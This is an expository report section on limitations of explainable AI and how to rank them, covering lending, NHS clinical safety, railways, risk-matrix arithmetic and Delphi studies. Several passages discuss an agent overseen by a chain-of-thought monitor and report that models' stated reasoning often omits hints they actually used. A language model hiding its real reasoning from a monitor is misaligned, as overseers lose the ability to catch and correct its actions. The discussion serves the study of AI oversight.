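Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid most of these problems by having organisations use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. This is the main argument of her 2019 article, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite for its criticism of LIME and SHAP.

Like Afroogh and colleagues, she argues that a separate explanation cannot be completely faithful. She also disputes that interpretable models are usually less accurate. For data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income and missed payments, many models often fit about equally well, so at least one is likely to be simple. Her best-known example is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

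Cynthia Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version of the proposal would only require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. An interpretable model would give a lender a considerable legal advantage, because the lender could read the reasons for a refusal directly from the model.

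One reply is that the complex model is sometimes better. If it reduced wrongful refusals from 5% to 4% of 100,000 applicants, 1,000 more people would get a loan they should have received, and most of them would probably value the loan more than a clear refusal letter. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues make a similar point about banks' ability to manage risk. They also acknowledge the view of the Canadian banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute that complex models do not always predict more accurately.

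Another reply is that a model can be interpretable in principle but still too complex for people to understand. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a theory that people can follow only about seven rules at once, and they warn that supervisors may struggle even with inherently interpretable models. A decision tree with 300 branches would give an applicant an exact reason, but a board could hardly understand the whole tree. A third reply is that for some tasks, such as summarising a customer's letters, nobody has an interpretable model that performs as well as a large language model.

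After these replies, the disagreement is smaller than it seems. Rudin's proposed rule would allow a complex model that is truly more accurate, and the FSI paper's proposals would make banks justify choosing one. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often complex models are more accurate, which is a factual question. A bank can answer it for its own data by building a good interpretable model and comparing its accuracy with that of a complex one. Rudin has the better case for ordinary credit decisions, where the data are tabular and the law requires true reasons, but her case is weaker for fraud detection in free text or images.

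### Banks that use other companies' models

Interpretable models and better explanation methods don't help a bank that cannot inspect the AI it uses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report a UK survey in which half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it. Few banks can afford to build their own large language models, and suppliers may refuse to explain how theirs work or what data they used to train them.

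Supervisors have responded very differently. The US guidelines let a bank adjust its checks and rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and recording how the output responds) and on comparisons with other models. Japan's guidelines allow validation based on the best available information. Under the United Arab Emirates' guidelines, a third-party model is unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it. The same limitation therefore rules out a model in the United Arab Emirates but is only an inconvenience in the United States and Japan.

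Under the US approach, a bank can learn a lot about a supplier's credit model if it can run the model freely. It can find counterfactuals, measure refusal rates for different groups and detect sudden changes. But it cannot check whether the supplier trained the model on suitable data, or confirm that next month's version will be the same. If the supplier charges for each query or limits the number of queries, the bank's tests become less thorough.

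The EU's amended rules could improve access, though for some banks more than others. They require a supplier and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the necessary information and technical access. This would help a bank that built its own credit-scoring system on a purchased language model, because the bank would be the provider. A bank that bought a finished scoring system would only be a deployer, and would mainly depend on the instructions required by Article 13 of the Act. The Omnibus postponed both sets of duties until December 2027, so until then a bank's access depends largely on what it can negotiate.

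The cheapest way to address lack of access is probably through the purchase contract. A bank can insist on documentation, notice of every update and the right to run its own tests before it buys a model, when it has much more bargaining power than it will afterwards.

### How the order changes in hospitals

Lenders usually give an explanation after a decision, but hospitals can also use explanations as continuing evidence that a system is safe, which changes the order of limitations. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes this use under the two clinical-safety standards of England's National Health Service (NHS), DCB0129 and DCB0160. Gigiu is an independent researcher, and his proposal is not NHS policy. The standards already require a hazard log and a documented safety case, but they were written for software that always gives the same output for the same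 input.

The proposal adds explanations at five stages. Developers would first use overall attributions to look for hazards, such as dependence on a biased input. They would then check explanations of individual cases against clinical expectations, test whether clinicians can use them, and summarise the findings in the safety case. After release, the hospital would watch for changes in the explanations.

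Unstable explanations are much more serious here than in lending. Suppose that, according to SHAP, a sepsis warning system relies mostly on a blood test in January but mostly on heart rate in June. The hospital would investigate in case the model had got worse. If the two measurements carry much the same information, retraining could have swapped them without changing any warnings. Staff would then have wasted their time, and might ignore a later shift that did reflect a problem with the model.

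The failure of explanations to improve decisions also moves up the ranking. Gigiu's plan to test usability with clinicians is sensible if the tests measure whether clinicians reject wrong advice, not only whether they find an explanation clear. Checking explanations against clinical expectations can favour unfaithful ones, as in the example of the hospital label on X-rays.

### Why the order changes again on railways

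Railway engineers set a much stricter condition for safety-critical functions. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom report in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the industry currently keeps AI out of these functions. A function at the highest safety level must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. An obstacle detector that checked the track once a second with 99% accuracy would make 36 errors an hour. Not every error would be dangerous, but the gap is so large that even a perfect explanation would not make the detector acceptable. Explainability is necessary here, but AI usually fails the accuracy requirement first.

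When a railway does need to explain a safety-critical decision, unfaithful explanation is the most serious limitation. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues hold that only models interpretable by design are a safe basis for trust, a position close to Rudin's. They point out that SHAP can misrepresent a model when its inputs are correlated, as they often are in railway data. By contrast, an auditor can follow every step of a rule-based system for setting signals and points.

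They also recommend defining the conditions in which a system may operate. In a manufacturing example, a system that inspects welds may only be used on images with a certain brightness, rotated by no more than 30 degrees. Like an output floor for bank capital, such a limit can reduce the damage from a model that nobody fully understands, and engineers can enforce it without explaining any individual decision.

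The order is different again for maintenance. An engineer warned about a faulty track circuit can inspect it before acting, so an occasional false explanation may lead only to a wasted trip. An uninformative explanation matters more, because an engineer told only that "the voltage was unusual" still has to search the whole circuit for the fault.

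## A worked ranking and how to check it

The order of the limitations depends on the use, so four catalogue entries are scored below separately for two imaginary systems. One is a bank's credit model, which scores applications from tabular data and has to supply reasons for refusals. The other is an agent, a language model that uses tools to read a company's email, run code and make payments. Another program reads the agent's chain of thought and alerts a person if anything looks wrong.

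### Four limitations scored for two systems

Each limitation gets two scores from 1 to 5. The first is the harm it could do if nobody noticed it, from an inconvenience (1) to severe harm on a large scale (5). The second is how much the safety or legal argument for the system depends on the explanation, from hardly at all (1) to almost entirely (5). Good alternative evidence lowers the second score. All the scores are illustrative.

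| Limitation | Bank's credit model | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting explanations | 4 × 5 = 20 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Wrong audience | 4 × 4 = 16 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Incomplete coverage | 2 × 2 = 4 | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| Unreliable stated reasoning | 1 × 1 = 1 | 5 × 4 = 20 |

For the bank, conflicting explanations score 5 on the second scale because nothing can replace the reason in a refusal letter. They score 4 for harm because data scientists told Krishna and colleagues that explanations often disagree, and because an applicant could spend a year on the wrong problem. Explanations written for the wrong audience could do similar harm, because an applicant cannot act on a reason she does not understand, but she can ask the bank what it means. The evidence for this second limitation is thinner because it comes mainly from the practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues, not from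 applicants.

Incomplete coverage scores low because the bank does not have to explain the whole model to the applicant and can test a small model by running it thousands of times. Unreliable stated reasoning gets the minimum score because the credit model writes no reasoning, and it would get a zero if the scale had one.

The agent scores highest on unreliable stated reasoning because its monitor depends on the chain of thought. Anthropic's tests found that models often left out a hint they had used. The second score is 4 rather than 5 because the company also limits what the agent may spend. Incomplete coverage could hide an equally dangerous plan, but examining the agent's internals is only a check on other evidence, including behavioural tests, as in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Conflicting explanations and wrong audience score low because the overseers are engineers who can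 rerun a method or ask for a different one.

The order nearly reverses between the two systems. Averaging the columns would not produce a useful general ranking, because the averages run only from 9.5 to 12 and describe neither system. A published ranking should therefore state in its title the use it applies to.

### Legal conditions and tractability

The bank should check its legal duties before it looks at these scores. An explanation that the applicant cannot understand does not comply with the GDPR. Disagreement between methods does not by itself break the law, as long as the reason the bank gives is true. A lender in the EU should therefore deal with "wrong audience" first, even though it scored 16 and "conflicting explanations" scored 20.

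Tractability belongs in a separate column, preferably in words so that nobody multiplies it by the other scores. The bank could test draft letters on a few dozen applicants within weeks. It could also choose one method and baseline in advance, which would make its letters consistent but would not show that it had chosen the right method. For the agent, experts disagree about whether more work on circuits would achieve much.

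Multiplying tractability into the score can give a dangerous problem a low rank because it is hard to solve. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, access control for AI models got 4.75 for importance, one of the highest ratings, but only 2.75 for tractability. The product, 13.06, is lower than explainability's, even though experts considered explainability less important. The survey report partly avoids this problem by listing the areas with the largest gaps between the two ratings in a separate table.

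### What multiplying the scores assumes

Suppose one limitation scores 5 for harm and 1 for dependence, and another scores 2 for harm and 3 for dependence. Multiplying the scores ranks the second limitation higher, by 6 to 5, while adding them ranks the first higher, also by 6 to 5. The order therefore depends on whether the scores are multiplied or added.

These are ordinal scores, which put levels in order but do not measure the distance between them. According to Quality Digest, a magazine on quality management, addition is meaningful only if the step from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 2 to 3. Multiplication also needs a true zero. Nobody has shown that the steps on a harm scale are equal, and the top one is probably much larger than the others. If the top level were labelled 10 instead of 5, the levels would stay in the same order, but the first limitation would now score higher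 whether the scores were multiplied (10 against 6) or added (11 against 5).

Risk matrices, tables that combine a rating for likelihood with one for severity, have drawn the same criticism. Wolters Kluwer, an information company, objects to a matrix in guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority because its scores make a remote chance of a hazardous event look twice as risky as an improbable chance of a major one. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that standards had encouraged many organisations to adopt them although little research had tested whether they improve decisions. He also argued that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, partly because very different risks can get the same rating.

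On the severity scale that Saeri and colleagues used for AI risks, "severe" financial loss runs from $100 million to $10 billion, so two losses at the same level can differ a hundredfold. "Catastrophic" starts at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. The researchers raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

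Car makers have had a similar problem with failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a part can fail. They used to rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings to get a "risk priority number". A brake failure rated 10, 2 and 3 would score 60, while a rattling door panel rated 3, 6 and 5 would score 90. According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*, the American and German car industry associations dropped this number from their joint handbook in April 2019. Engineers now look up each combination of ratings in a table that assigns one of three priorities for action.

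A bank or an AI developer could make a similar table and decide, for example, that a named person must deal with any limitation that has a harm score of 5, however low its other score. The ratings would still be rough, but the organisation would have decided openly how to treat scores such as 5 and 1 instead of relying on arithmetic.

Risk matrices also have defenders, such as Julian Talbot (2018), who acknowledges their many limitations but values them for prompting discussion and making priorities somewhat more consistent. He says the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. This is a good reason to use scores in a workshop and to write down the arguments people gave, because the product of the scores doesn't preserve them.

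For the bank, conflicting explanations score at least as high as wrong audience on both scales, wrong audience scores higher than incomplete coverage on both, and incomplete coverage scores higher than unreliable stated reasoning on both. Adding the scores, multiplying them or relabelling the levels would therefore give the same order. The same is true of the agent's scores. Identifying pairs in which one limitation scores at least as high on both scales is a useful first step, because only the remaining pairs need a rule for weighing harm against dependence.

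### Ranges in place of points

Another solution is to estimate harm in real units. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends ranges of values, probability distributions and scales with a true zero, such as money. Such an estimate can also include how often a limitation occurs, which the two scores in the example leave out.

Suppose the bank estimates that 200 to 2,000 refused applicants a year are given a main reason that would have been different under another accepted method, and that this costs each of them £100 to £1,000, or £20,000 to £2 million in total. It also estimates that 1,000 to 5,000 applicants misunderstand their letters, at a cost of £50 to £200 each, or £50,000 to £1 million in total. The second range lies inside the first, so the bank does not know which limitation is worse. The scores of 20 and 16 did not show this uncertainty. The bank could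 reduce the uncertainty by running a second method on last year's refusals and counting how often the main reason changes.

Nobody has comparable figures for the agent, and a realistic estimate might range from no harm to a catastrophe. Experts can still divide 100 points among levels of harm, as the panel assembled by Saeri and colleagues did. This preserves information that an average loses. Assuming no new safeguards, the panel gave dangerous capabilities and competition between developers the same mean severity, 3.49 out of 5, but put the chance of a catastrophe at 21.5% for the first and 16.6% for the second. The uncertainty ranges for the two percentages overlap, so this difference may not be real.

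### Comparing two limitations at a time

Raters who disagree about what a harm score of 4 means may still agree on which of two limitations is worse for a particular system. Comparing every pair of the ten limitations takes 45 judgements. In one version of pairwise comparison, the analytic hierarchy process, raters also estimate how many times more important one limitation is than the other, and the organiser converts their answers into weights that add up to 1.

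For example, a rater might consider wrong audience twice as important as incomplete coverage, and incomplete coverage three times as important as unreliable stated reasoning. Wrong audience should then be six times as important as unreliable stated reasoning, which gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If she compares those two directly and says "twice", her answers are inconsistent and the organiser can ask her to reconsider. Rating each limitation separately from 1 to 5 would not reveal the inconsistency.

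In *What is the focus of XAI in UI design?*, Lei, He and Zeng (2024) used the process to rank four principles for designing the screens that present explanations. They built a web page for each principle, and each page explained an AI's diagnosis of coronary heart disease. Nineteen people rated the pages on five standards, including trust and ease of understanding. Equal weights would have been 0.25 each. Sensitivity, or adapting the explanation to the user's situation and state of mind, came first with a weight of 0.3296, and flexibility, or explaining in several ways, came second with 0.3014.

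With 19 participants, the four decimal places mean little, and another group could easily reverse the top two. Each principle was also represented by only one page. The page for sensitivity comforted an anxious patient, which people may have liked whether or not it explained the diagnosis well.

### Delphi studies of explanations

Delphi studies, such as the one by Saeri and colleagues, keep the experts' ratings anonymous so that forceful people cannot dominate, as they can in a meeting. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels in medical Delphi*, a pilot study in pathology, identifies the lack of an agreed definition of consensus as a major flaw and recommends that researchers set a threshold before they start. When Saeri and colleagues asked who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for it, they required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median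 and more than 60% to be exactly on it for consensus.

Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI*, ran a two-round Delphi study on what makes a good explanation in healthcare. They took 21 qualities from published papers and asked clinicians, AI developers and theorists to rate the importance of each from 1 to 7. Seventeen qualities got a rating of at least 5 from more than 70% of participants and went on to the second round, along with one that participants had suggested. Kyrimi and colleagues classed a quality as "important and critical" if at least 80% of second-round participants rated it 5 or higher. The table lists five of the 18 qualities, each with the limitation closest to its absence.

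| Quality | Rated 5 or higher | Number of people, out of 32 | Closest limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to its purpose | 97% | 31 | Wrong audience |
| Informative | 94% | 30 | Uninformative explanation |
| Suited to its user | 91% | 29 | Wrong audience |
| Faithful | 84% | 27 | Unfaithful explanation |
| Robust to small changes of input | 75% | 24 | Unstable explanation |

This is probably the closest published study to an expert ranking of the catalogue's entries, and it ranks wrong audience above unfaithful explanation. But the first quality in the table is only four people ahead of faithfulness. Objectivity, which 26 people rated 5 or higher, would have dropped out of the critical group if one of them had rated it below 5. Fourteen of the 32 people had also missed the first round, so they had no earlier answers to reconsider.

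The choice of participants may matter more. Kyrimi and colleagues invited 135 people, and 39 took part in at least one round. They also approached 17 regulators, none of whom responded, and they did not include patients. A regulator who has to decide whether a hospital's explanation is true might well rank faithfulness first.

Participants' comments show that they marked down causal explanations partly because these are hard to produce for many models, so the importance ratings partly reflect how feasible an explanation is. Participants also rated interactive explanations as desirable but not essential, yet often asked for more interaction when choosing between actual explanations of two medical cases. Ratings of an abstract quality may therefore be a poor guide to what people want in practice.

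A forced choice can help when nearly everything gets a high rating. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026), which develops a guideline for writing explainability requirements, asked practitioners to rate the usefulness of each property and to name their top five. It kept the properties that did well on both.

A Delphi panel can also agree on something too general to use. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) warns that answers may drift towards averages and lose the conditions and exceptions that experts had in mind. For example, a panel asked to rate conflicting explanations without a stated use would lose the difference between the bank and the agent. Stumpf, Teso and Daly discuss how evaluation criteria relate to the context of use in a section of *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar on evaluating explanations. A panel on the catalogue's entries should therefore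 rate one use at a time, and the organisers should publish the reasons with the scores.

More rounds will not settle every disagreement. Saeri and colleagues distinguish disagreement about who is exposed to a risk, which better evidence could resolve, from disagreement about who should be responsible, which depends largely on values. Similarly, a bank can measure how often two methods disagree, but deciding how many confusing letters are as bad as one false reason is a value judgment.

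### Testing how firm the order is

The simplest test is to change one score at a time by one point. If the bank's harm score for conflicting explanations falls from 4 to 3, the product drops to 15, just below wrong audience. If the agent's second score for incomplete coverage rises from 3 to 4, it ties with unreliable stated reasoning at 20. But no single change of one point moves either system's top two limitations below its bottom two. The scores therefore support dividing each system's limitations into two groups, but the order within each group is uncertain.

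Anyone who adds the scores should also test the weights. With scores of (5, 1) and (2, 3), the first limitation ranks higher when harm has more than 40% of the weight and lower when it has less. Publishing this threshold is more useful than defending one choice of weights, because readers can see whether their own priorities would change the order.

A second team can then score the same entries without seeing the first team's results. If both teams had the same evidence and their scores still differ by two or three points, the definitions are probably too vague.

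### Signs of a bad ranking

Some faults are visible without repeating the work:

- The order changes with a small change of weight, but the ranking still gives every limitation its own place.
- Raters score their own field. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues was anonymous, so they could not check whether experts favoured the areas they worked on. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, over-reliance on AI came 20th for severity among experts who claimed knowledge of it, but 8th when the whole panel chose its main concerns. The two questions were different, so this does not prove bias, but it does show how much the choice of raters and question can matter. Organisers should record each rater's field and compare insiders with outsiders.
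- Entries overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI helping someone to make a biological weapon could belong under either "weapons and cyberattacks" or "dangerous capabilities". Both categories are in their top five, so one fear may have helped to fill two places.
- No score points to evidence. A reader who doubts a 4 should be able to find the experiment, survey or argument behind it, and see which of these it is.
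- Nothing has changed since new results came out. The top-ranked area in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues had only three ratings for importance and four for tractability, so a handful of new answers could move it.

### When to revise the scores

O'Brien and colleagues warn that survey results can quickly become outdated. New problems with reasoning models had already emerged by the time they published, and respondents had suggested 16 research areas missing from the original list. The people who set the scores should record beside each one what would change it, instead of waiting for a fixed annual review.

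The bank's score of 1 for unreliable stated reasoning should stand only until the bank uses a language model in the decision. If it starts using one to summarise applicants' letters and recommend an outcome, both scores for that entry could rise to 4. The bank should also review its scores when a court interprets one of its duties, when it changes supplier, and before the AI Act's requirements for credit models begin in December 2027.

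The company with the agent should revise its scores whenever it changes the underlying model or gives the agent a new tool. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so a customer switching to Astra would have good reason to reconsider how much its safety argument relies on reading that reasoning. The company should also review its scores immediately if the monitor misses an incident, or if a repair works in tests by people who did not invent it.

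If scores can be revised too freely, a manager who dislikes the result could adjust them until a problem that is cheaper to fix comes first. Anyone who changes a score should have to name new evidence or a change in the system. The old score, the date and the reason should stay in the record.

The bank can also check its ranking against the complaints it receives. If it receives 300 complaints in a year about incomprehensible letters and 12 about reasons that seem wrong, it may have put the two limitations in the wrong order. But applicants notice a confusing letter much more easily than they notice that another explanation method would have given a different reason, so the bank should explain a sample of its refusals again with a second method before it changes the scores.
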